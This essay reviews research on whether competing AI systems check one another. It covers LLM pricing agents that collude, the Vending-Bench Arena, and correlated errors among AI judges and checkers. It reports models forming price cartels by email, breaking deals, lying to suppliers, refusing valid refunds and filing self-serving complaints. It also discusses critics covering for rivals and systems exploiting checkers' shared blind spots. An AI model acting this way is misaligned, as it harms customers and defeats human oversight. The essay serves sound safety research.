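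Companies may also unintentionally remove useful differences between pricing programs by tuning the programs' instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite two sellers' shared instructions, based on records of their performance. The sellers' prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The effect carried over to markets not used in the tuning. Total profit did not change significantly, so this is evidence of more stable high prices rather than higher ones.

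### Forcing one seller to cheat

None of these results shows that the sellers enforce high prices on one another. A cartel needs enforcement, meaning a response that makes cheating unprofitable. If nobody cheats, prices look the same whether or not anybody would respond. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore make one seller cheat and observe how the other responds.

Tran and Yu let a market run for a while and then copy it, including every seller's notes and memory. In the copy, they lower one seller's next price, for example by 10 percent, and then let both versions continue. Language models choose their words partly at random, so Tran and Yu give the two versions the same random numbers. Any difference between the versions should then come from the price cut.

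Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the audit makes one of them charge 1.63 in the copy. Tran and Yu score the other seller's response as 1 if it charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original, because it has matched the cut in full. They score the response as 0 if it charges 1.81 in both.

A response above 0 is not necessarily punishment, because a seller that considers only today's profit will also lower its price somewhat when a rival does, to avoid losing too many customers. In this market, such a seller lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it is clearly larger than that and the cheating is unprofitable once several later rounds are counted.

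Tran and Yu checked the method on sellers they knew would punish. Q-learning programs like Calvano's cut their own price by 1.3 times as much as the cheater had, and the cheater lost money. A language model explicitly told to punish cut its price by 1.72 times as much, and cheating it was not profitable either. The copying is less exact with models that run on OpenAI's computers. In a trial without a forced cut, the two versions gave identical answers in only 23 to 45 percent of cases, compared with 94 to 98 percent for models that Tran and Yu ran themselves. This makes the results noisier but shouldn't bias them.

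Tran and Yu then tested nine language models as sellers, with ordinary instructions to make a profit. Only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting, matching a 10 percent price cut in full when a seller maximizing only its immediate profit would have matched 37 percent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of its eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

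Changing the currency gave one clue to why some of the other models' prices were high. If every amount in the market is ten times as large, a sensible seller's price will also be ten times as large, and so will a cartel's. But for six of the seven sellers that Tran and Yu tested this way, prices changed relative to the competitive and monopoly prices. These models seem to tend toward particular numbers, whatever those numbers are worth.

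This may also apply to the earlier experiments, none of which forced a seller to cheat. The three sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues settled at $2.00, which is the full cartel price but also a round number and exactly twice the cost. Gemini's 3.00 and Claude's 2.50 are round numbers too. In Lee's experiment, sellers sometimes undercut each other of their own accord, and the response was weak for a cartel. After round 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and a Claude seller 18 percent of the time.

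Part of Fish and colleagues' evidence that their sellers punished price cuts was that a seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an open model, gpt-oss-20b, that they had told to care only about the current round and that had no reason to punish anyone. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of punishment. Fish and colleagues also had other evidence, including what the sellers wrote and how they behaved when the researchers restarted them with different plans. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, the model used in the original experiment, so it remains open whether the sellers in that experiment were punishing price cuts.

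Models' written answers are not a reliable guide to how they set prices. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their answers but never did either. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 percent of its answers and did retaliate.

The audit tests a single price cut in a single round, so a seller that punished only large or repeated cuts could pass it. It also left out the most capable models from companies other than OpenAI. Still, high prices alone seem to be poor evidence of a cartel, and many of the language models researchers have tested seem to overcharge without punishing rivals that cut prices.

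Stopping sellers from seeing each other's prices helps if they punish one another, but better instructions might be enough if they overcharge out of habit. When Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion, GPT-5-mini's price fell to between $1.03 and $1.05 in three of four set-ups, barely above cost. In the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, banning collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but penalties from an outside enforcement system did. The two studies used different markets and models, so it is too early to say which result is typical. A company that profits from high prices would also have little reason to add the instruction.

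### What sellers learn from the rivals they train with

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training makes the profitable ones more likely. They varied only the rival the model faced during training.

When the model trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive price, whatever its rival did. It kept adding 0.50 even when all amounts were ten times larger and the competitive markup was 4.73. Copies of the model rarely cheated on one another consistently, so training did not reward it for responding to its rival.

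Another version trained against a program that always copied the model's last price. Undercutting such a rival is pointless, and the model learned to keep its price high. When Tran and Yu paired it with its own copy, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But neither responded when the other was forced to cut its price, so the model had not learned to deter undercutting, which would have been profitable.

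A third version trained against a program that undercut the monopoly price about half the time. The model could deter the program from undercutting for ten rounds by pricing at least 0.10 below both the program's price and the competitive price, a costly response that Tran and Yu call a price war. Instead, it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of it also charged twice their cost and earned almost the same profit as the pair that ignored cuts, and only the audit revealed the difference between the two pairs. In four of nine training runs, matching made a 10 percent cut unprofitable. Smaller cuts were still profitable, so even these cartels were weak.

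None of the language models learned on its own to respond to cheating with a price war, although this would have stopped the cheating and been more profitable. Each training run included about 40,000 responses to cheating, and the model tried a price war in only 5 to 23 of them. Training can only strengthen behavior that sometimes occurs. Simple Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to use price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience.

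Tran and Yu then forced the model to start a price war in one of every ten responses to cheating, and trained it as if it had chosen to do so. In all four runs, it learned to start price wars on its own. In three of them, however, it did so only in situations like those in training. At the price where two copies usually settled, it went back to matching the cut once, so cheating was profitable again.

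### Price cuts and resistance to a misaligned system

Price competition is one of the easiest ways for rivals to restrain one another. A seller can see that its rival is charging too much and can profit immediately by undercutting it, because customers tend to switch to the lower price. A system meant to expose a misaligned rival has a harder task, since it must recognize conduct that the rival may be hiding and then persuade people to act on its report. If programs often fail to compete on price, it is unwise to assume that they will expose misaligned rivals simply because there are many of them.

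Overcharging is a special kind of misconduct, though, because every seller in the market gains from it. If a misaligned system steals computing power from its rivals, they lose and have a reason to resist. The pricing experiments resemble Yudkowsky's story about a designer and an inspector who split the proceeds of a dangerous design. They are almost no evidence about LeCun's scenario, in which a good AI fights a bad one.

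The experiments don't support Yudkowsky's view very strongly either. He expects systems much more capable than these to understand one another and cooperate on purpose, while most of the sellers in the audit had no strategy towards their rivals. It is a little worrying that the one model that punished cheating without being told to was GPT-5.2, which had been set to reason at length. A smaller model with the same setting did not punish, but Tran and Yu could not tell whether the difference came from the model or from the notes it kept between rounds.

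A check can fail through habit as easily as through conspiracy. The model that trained only with copies of itself never faced a rival that cheated consistently, and did not learn to respond to one. An AI critic that has worked only with honest systems might likewise not have learned to respond to a dishonest one. Brin's rewards for reporting would help only if the critic considers what it would gain, and a critic with a fixed routine might keep approving things regardless. Developers could include examples of misconduct in its training, but Tran and Yu's forced price wars suggest that the examples would have to resemble the cases it later encounters.

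The cartel condition also helps distinguish one-time plots from repeated collusion. A cartel can punish a cheat next week, but a group of AI systems that tries to seize power once may have no later chance to punish one. The discount factor in the formula is then zero, as in the game with twenty systems, and the plot holds only if each member gains at least as much from it as from betraying the others. Two critics that approve each other's work every day are like the petrol stations or Christiano's cookie thieves, so a small reward for reporting may not outweigh years of mutual favors.

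Tran and Yu's method could test such critics. A developer could copy a working group of AI critics, force one critic in the copy to approve a plan with a known flaw, and see whether the others report it. Without such a test, the developer couldn't tell from the record of a group that never reports anything whether its members are honest or would never report one another. The forced approval would have to be convincing, because a capable critic that recognized the test might report that approval and still keep quiet about a real one.

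## AI sellers that could write to one another in a simulated vending business

The sellers in most of the pricing experiments could see each other's prices but could not send messages, so any collusion between them had to be tacit. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, lets the sellers in its Vending-Bench Arena email one another. Models from competing developers run vending machines there side by side, and they can explicitly propose a cartel, accept or refuse one, and threaten a seller that breaks it.

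### The rules

The Arena extends Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which tests one model at a time. The model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and runs the business for one simulated year. It finds wholesalers on the internet, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Some wholesalers try to cheat it. The location costs $2 a day, and the game ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs tells the model to maximize its profits and adds that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

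In the Arena, three or four models each run a machine at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each is scored only on its own balance. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in the July 2026 round, the sellers wrote under human names. They knew their rivals were AI systems, but not which ones. They could complain about a rival to an imaginary management, which accepted the complaints but never intervened.

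The simulation has few sellers, who can communicate freely and who face the same decisions every day, which is close to the arrangement Drexler advises against. The main obstacle to a cartel is that a seller can win nearly all the customers by charging slightly less than the others.

### Five rounds in 2026

The sellers came from Anthropic (the Claude models Opus and Fable), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Kimi).

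| Month | Sellers | Price agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | Opus 4.6 organized a cartel |
| May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 joined some, but fewer than earlier Claude models |
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games, and all three sellers broke agreements |
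| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

In February, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals to coordinate prices, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. The American magazine Inc. describes an email in which Opus 4.6 told one seller that it was coordinating with "Owen Johnson", the name GPT-5.2 was using. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model sent the other sellers to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

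Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often, and Andon Labs found none of the lying and power-seeking it had seen in other recent Claude models. But in one game, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, and agreed to a deal. It raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent and later wrote that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also asked a seller that had abandoned the agreed prices to return to them, and warned that the seller would run out of money first in a price war.

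When Opus 4.8 refused to join a cartel, it seemed to do so because it feared the consequences, in one case writing that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused because it considered collusion unethical. Fear is a weaker safeguard because it lasts only as long as the model thinks it might be punished, and nobody in the Arena punished collusion.

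Fable 5 colluded more readily, proposing every cartel in its five Arena games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that early in one game it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later it considered proposing a price agreement to "Owen", because the two were losing money in a price war, and reasoned that the deal could pass as "market stabilization". It still finished behind both of its rivals, including GPT-5.5, which never joined a cartel. A seller outside a cartel can profit from the cartel's high prices, but Fable 5 had also done worse than Opus 4.7 when playing alone, so it may simply have been worse at running the business.

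Five games are too few to compare models, so Andon Labs ran 24 more simulations of a different kind of business. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but far from certain. Fable 5 may have formed more cartels partly because it wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, but its emails were also more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8's to be about coordination.

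Collusion did not rise or fall steadily across the five rounds. Anthropic's models organized cartels in February, fewer in May, more in June and July, and none in September. GPT-5.5 refused every offer, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a cartel. A company that chose a model as its seller because it had refused to collude could find that the upgraded version colludes.

### Promises worth one cent

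The July round had sellers from three developers in two countries, and they reached agreements easily. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14.

Opus 5 was even less trustworthy. It offered to divide the market by type of product, and it agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut its partners on the most profitable items. Over the six games it broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

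Even a one-cent price cut can be very profitable. Suppose the three machines together sell 30 bottles a day, whatever the price. If all three charge $2.15, each sells ten and earns $6.50 a day. A seller that charges $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15 sells all 30 and earns $19.20. When the others match its price, each earns $6.40 a day, so the cheater keeps the extra $12.70 from the first day and loses only ten cents a day afterwards. To take that gain away, the other two would have to sell at cost for two days. Tran and Yu also found, with some of the models they trained, that matching a tiny price cut does not punish the seller that made it.

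The cheating helped the sellers' customers very little at first. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, a bottle cost one cent less than the cartel had agreed, but still 43 percent more than the sellers had paid for it. Sellers that undercut one another a cent at a time could take weeks to reach a competitive price, and might agree on a new minimum before then.

Some models also looked for better ways to enforce a deal than emailed threats. Opus 5 began selling goods wholesale to its rivals and offered discounts only to those that kept their retail prices where it wanted them. Fable 5 had similarly planned to make a competitor depend on it as a wholesale customer. A seller that supplies its rivals can punish a price cut by withholding stock, which costs it less than a price war. If these schemes had worked, they would have held sellers to their agreements, as quotas and yearly settlements did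 for the lysine producers.

The results give some support to both Drexler and Yudkowsky. The models could start a cartel by email, without needing to be copies of one another, read each other's code or know who their partners were. This is evidence against expecting systems from different developers to avoid colluding. But the models did not reliably keep their promises, even though the cartel would have been profitable for all of them, and Drexler worries least about plots that fail if a single member betrays them.

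However, Sol and Opus 5 broke their agreements to get more of the money for themselves. A similar system might keep quiet about a dangerous plan if it gained more by doing so.

### A complaint about the wrong offense

In July, after Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the management and asked it to intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it. Sol had been the first to break the agreement. The management did nothing about this or any other complaint.

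Sol complained that Opus 5 had gone below the agreed price, though the real offense was the agreement itself. If management had granted Sol's request, it would have punished a price cut and protected the cartel. This is a problem for Brin's proposal to reward AI systems that denounce one another, because a system may accuse a rival to harm it, and the conduct it objects to may be what protects the public.

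A competent investigator could still have used the complaint, because asking what price Opus 5 had undercut would have led to Sol's emails proposing the minimum. Under a leniency program, a cartel member can also be useful even if it reports the cartel to hurt a rival. The Arena had no investigator, so it shows only that a model will sometimes use a complaint form, not whether complaints with consequences would have deterred cartels. Opus 4.8's worries about getting reported suggest that they might have deterred at least some models.

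### Competition without cartels

The September round is the most encouraging for people who want AI sellers to compete. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models formed a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. Each model earned less than when it ran a machine alone, by 12 percent for Opus 5.5, 25 percent for Grok 4.7 and 27 percent for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

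Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to their suppliers, though. In one of its solo runs, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing wholesaler that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The wholesaler matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which rules out memory slips. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that its suppliers had not charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals, and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

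Competition among the wholesalers made the lie about soda profitable, because each wanted the order and could not see what the others charged. Competition among the sellers did not protect customers who were owed refunds. Opus 5.5 refused refunds, Grok 4.7 refused most of them, and Opus 5 had ignored valid requests in July. Andon Labs lists the weekday, season, weather and price among the things that affect a machine's sales, but not the machine's reputation, so a seller could apparently keep a customer's money without losing business.

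### How much the results can bear

Each Arena round consists of only a few games, and the mix of models varies between games. Opus 4.8 might not have formed any cartels in June if Fable 5 had not invited it. Andon Labs concedes that a handful of runs supports only weak comparisons. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers see Vending-Bench more as a source of individual observations than as a sound way to rank models by reliability.

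The models often identified their setting as a simulation. Opus 4.8 justified one deal by noting that messages about prices were allowed "in this sim", and Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were not real. One could argue that a model that forms a cartel in a game is no more a fraud than a person who bluffs at poker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can. A model that mistook a real shop for another test would behave as it had in the Arena. Conversely, a model that expects to be graded on its honesty may behave better in a test than in a real shop.

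The instructions matter as much as the setting. Andon Labs told the models that only money would count, gave them a way to contact their rivals, and did not tell them that price-fixing was forbidden. A real owner would normally want a seller to obey the law and could say so, though the earlier pricing experiments gave conflicting results on how much this helps. An owner who cares mostly about profit might still give instructions much like those in the Arena, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed out of cartels even under those instructions.

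Almost everything known about the Arena comes from Andon Labs, which built it. The company chose which emails and private reasoning to publish, and it decided what counted as a cartel or a broken agreement. It has worked with Anthropic on other vending experiments, though its unflattering accounts of Claude show no sign of favoritism. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, lists scores for the single-player test in *Vending-Bench 2*, but it takes them from Andon Labs' own leaderboard. News reports have also introduced errors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's average balance in the competition as $11,182, which is its result from playing alone.

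Andon Labs has since built *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which AI systems think up businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers, so misconduct can't be excused on the grounds that no real people are harmed. Two of the businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs and Santa Picked Up, had made six sales between them and lost $680. Businesses this different probably have few customers in common, so the test is a poor place to look for cartels.

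## Errors that AI systems share

Rivals can fail to check one another because they gain from it, as when sellers keep prices high or critics cover for one another. They can also fail when all of them are honest and trying hard, because they overlook the same things.

### Twenty checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose a developer asks twenty AI systems to look for a dangerous flaw in a plan, and each misses it 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all twenty miss the flaw only 1.2 percent of the time (0.8 to the twentieth power). If they are copies that always give the same answer, all twenty miss it 80 percent of the time, so using twenty is no better than using one.

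Real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in one case out of ten, a common cause makes all twenty checkers give the same answer, perhaps because the text they all learned from lacks a fact. All twenty then miss the flaw in 80 percent of those cases and in 1.2 percent of the others, or about 9 percent of cases overall. The table shows this overall rate for different frequencies of the common cause.

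| Checkers | Never | 1 case in 100 | 1 case in 10 | Always |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 37% | 80% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 9.0% | 80% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.8% | 8.0% | 80% |

A common cause of error makes little difference with five checkers, because they miss so much anyway, but with a hundred it accounts for nearly all the misses. Going from twenty checkers to a hundred lowers the miss rate only from 9 percent to 8 percent.

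These figures also assume that flaws occur at random. A misaligned system trying to get a bad plan approved would look for a flaw that all the checkers tend to miss, and if it found one, the last column would apply.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards that record how language models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. Good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four answers to choose from, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would pick the same one 33 percent of the time, but pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten answers, the average was 42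 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often on their wrong answers, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

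Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market much like the example with twenty checkers. Up to twenty employers each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview. With language models, about 20 percent got none. Some of them were probably poor candidates any sensible employer would reject, so not all of these rejections were errors.

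Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. Each model was wrong 28 to 36 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of the nine would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right only 72 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine models would also almost never have been wrong on the same pair. This happened on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they all chose the same wrong answer.

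A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of c, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

The average correlation, c, in Kohli's panel was 0.39, so its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The corresponding figure for human annotators on the same items was 5.8. Adding more judges with the same average correlation brings the panel's figure closer to 1/c, so even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

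Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But other kinds of judging give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten openly available models, used as judges, were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, the style of the instructions or the training run did not remove the shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

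### Judges that favor models like themselves

Developers often use one language model to grade another, because human graders are slow and expensive. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* whether such judges favor models that resemble them.

They first needed a measure of resemblance that does not rise merely because both models are accurate. Theirs, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

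(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers are unrelated, both will be right 64 percent of the time and both will choose the same wrong option 1.3 percent of the time, so they will agree 65.3 percent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, CAPA divides the excess over chance, 9.7 points, by the largest possible excess, 34.7 points, to give 0.28. A value of 0 means the models are no more alike than chance, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA also accounts for how confident the models are, so two models that only slightly favour different answers still count as similar.

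Nine AI models acted as judges and graded the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, using their own knowledge instead of an answer key. The more a model resembled a judge, the higher the judge tended to score it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is justified, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. After allowing for the accuracy of the graded models, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked as right 71 percent of the answers from a smaller model in the same family and 67 percent of those from a Meta model. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Meta model got 51 percent right and the smaller Alibaba model got 41 percent.

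This bias can arise without any loyalty between models, because a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found the same effect. They also found that judges gave too little credit to models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong if it would have answered differently. So an AI critic is likely to be most lenient towards systems that reason as it does, and may raise false alarms about systems that are more accurate than it is.

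Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that companies deploy. If the trend continues, checks by other models will become less independent while people come to rely on them more. Both this study and Kim and colleagues' date from the first half of 2025, so they include none of today's leading models.

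### Whether the models are alike or the questions are hard

Students in different schools also tend to fail the same exam questions, because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that much of the apparent similarity between models may have the same cause. The paper re-examines data from the two leaderboards used in the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on.

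When Jo and colleagues added an estimate of each question's difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But the estimate comes from the models themselves, since a question counts as hard when many of them miss it. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will be rated as hard and the models will appear independent. When the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, they seemed unrelated, and their similarity became visible only after other companies' models joined the comparison. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

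On the larger leaderboard, some similarity remained. The models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built the models and how, and had little to do with accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that the models share some real structure, though they could not determine whether this is also true on the smaller leaderboard.

Why the checkers fail together makes little difference at first to someone who relies on them. Suppose each of the twenty checkers misses half of all dangers 65 percent of the time and the other half 95 percent of the time, an average of 80 percent, and their errors are otherwise independent. About 18 percent of the dangers will get past all twenty, compared with 1.2 percent if every danger were equally hard to detect. The reason matters when choosing a remedy. If the models share a blind spot, a different kind of model may catch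 what they miss, but if the danger is hard for every model to detect, adding variety will do little and only better checkers will help.

Some apparent shared errors come from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions on one test. In a few cases, nearly all the models chose the same answer, which was marked wrong because the test was flawed.

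### Why models resemble one another

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that language models share training text from sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It adds that most models have the same basic design, learn to predict the next word, and go through similar further training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that training on human ratings may also teach models similar habits, because raters reward similar ideas of a helpful answer. Design may matter less than the other factors, since Goel and colleagues found early signs that models with an unusual design were not different enough to reverse the trend toward shared errors.

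Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation and may pass on the older model's mistakes. Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. Two products can match closely with no publicly known connection, as the Google and Writer models do, so the number of brands is a poor measure of how many independent checkers there are.

Researchers disagree about whether models are growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave open-ended tasks to 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured how much answers from different companies' models differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means the same. When the task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe, the difference fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among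 the latest. For a broader set of everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, doubt that a single measure of meaning can settle whether models are becoming more alike. They compared models from five families released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures, including vocabulary, sentence structure and layout. Over that period, a single model's answers to the same question became more alike, but different models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the differences between them had clearly changed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes the related objection that earlier work judged answers to be alike by comparing them with answers to different questions, a standard by which answers to the same question will always look similar.

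A smaller comparison, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), points the other way again. It had models score the same company calls for qualities such as how clearly managers spoke. Newer models from different providers agreed more than older ones, but their agreement was still only 0.61.

The studies of creative writing have limited relevance to whether AI systems would catch one another's mistakes, since two models can describe a shoe in different words and still miss the same flaw in a plan. The trend Goel and colleagues reported is more relevant because it concerns mistakes. On current evidence, models from different developers share many errors, but it is uncertain whether the newest models share more than older ones.

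### Why companies may choose the same model

Farmers who all plant the same crop, a practice called monoculture, can lose everything to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used the term for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. They showed that this can do harm even without a disaster, and even if the algorithm is better than what each decision-maker had before.

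In an invented example loosely based on their model, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. Each firm's own staff rank the good applicant first 50 percent of the time, second 25 percent and third 25 percent. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks the good applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its own list.

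| Who ranks the applicants | Chance that a firm hires the good one | Chance that either firm does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own staff at both firms | 40.6% each | 81% |
| Staff at one firm, algorithm at the other | 37.5% with staff, 47.5% with the algorithm | 85% |
| The algorithm at both firms | 40% each | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other one does, so both buy it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. When the algorithm wrongly puts a poor applicant first, the second firm works from the same list and finds the good applicant only half the time, whereas its own staff would have found that applicant 62.5 percent of the time.

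Companies that buy AI checkers each want the most accurate model available, and none is paid for the variety it would add by choosing a different one. If they all choose the same model, a flaw that it misses gets through at all of them.

The harm in the example is small, and other work suggests that it may often be small in reality. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyzes markets of this general kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by philosophers, finds that several common objections to monoculture fail, but accepts the objection that several algorithms of equal quality supply more information than one. Checks between AI systems depend on that extra information, so the defense of monoculture in hiring gives little reason to expect such checks to work when the systems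 share errors.

Users do not currently seem to be concentrating on a few models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) measured the "effective number" of models in use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. This measure gives little weight to models that hardly anyone chooses. Four models with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, they count as fewer than two. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number rose by a factor of 2.4 for models and 2.7 for developers. OpenRouter is built for switching between models, so its customers are probably more willing than most to try different ones.

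The same analysis found that the performance gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 percent from July 2024 to September 2026. This supports the assumption that many systems will have comparable ability. But the studies of shared errors found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate, so having many strong models does not guarantee many independent checks.

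### Common errors in markets

Supporters of the view that rival AI systems would keep one another in check can point out that markets work despite shared errors. In a housing bubble, buyers and lenders overvalue the same houses at the same time, even though they risk their own money. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that converging methods of credit assessment "failed spectacularly" when the economy changed. Most market economies have survived such episodes.

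Markets survive shared errors partly because prices react. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose the carriers. On the first day, the models' choices were extremely similar. How long that lasted depended on the market's institutions, since prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the models did. A carrier that everyone wants becomes expensive or runs out of trucks, which gives the next customer a reason to look elsewhere.

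AI checkers that approve a bad plan get no sign of their mistake until the plan does damage. If the damage is modest, people can learn from it, as investors learn from a crash, and replace the checkers. If the checkers all wrongly approve a plan to take power, people might no longer be able to replace them.

### Choosing checkers that differ

Developers can also try to pick checkers with different weaknesses, which Drexler recommends as a protection against collusion too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, describe a way to do this without access to a model's inner workings. If two texts share patterns, a compression program can store them together in less space than it needs to store them separately. Tieman and Markou compressed answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended questions, and adjusted the results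 to reflect the order of the characters, not just how often each appeared. They then checked whether models that differed on this test also made different mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions.

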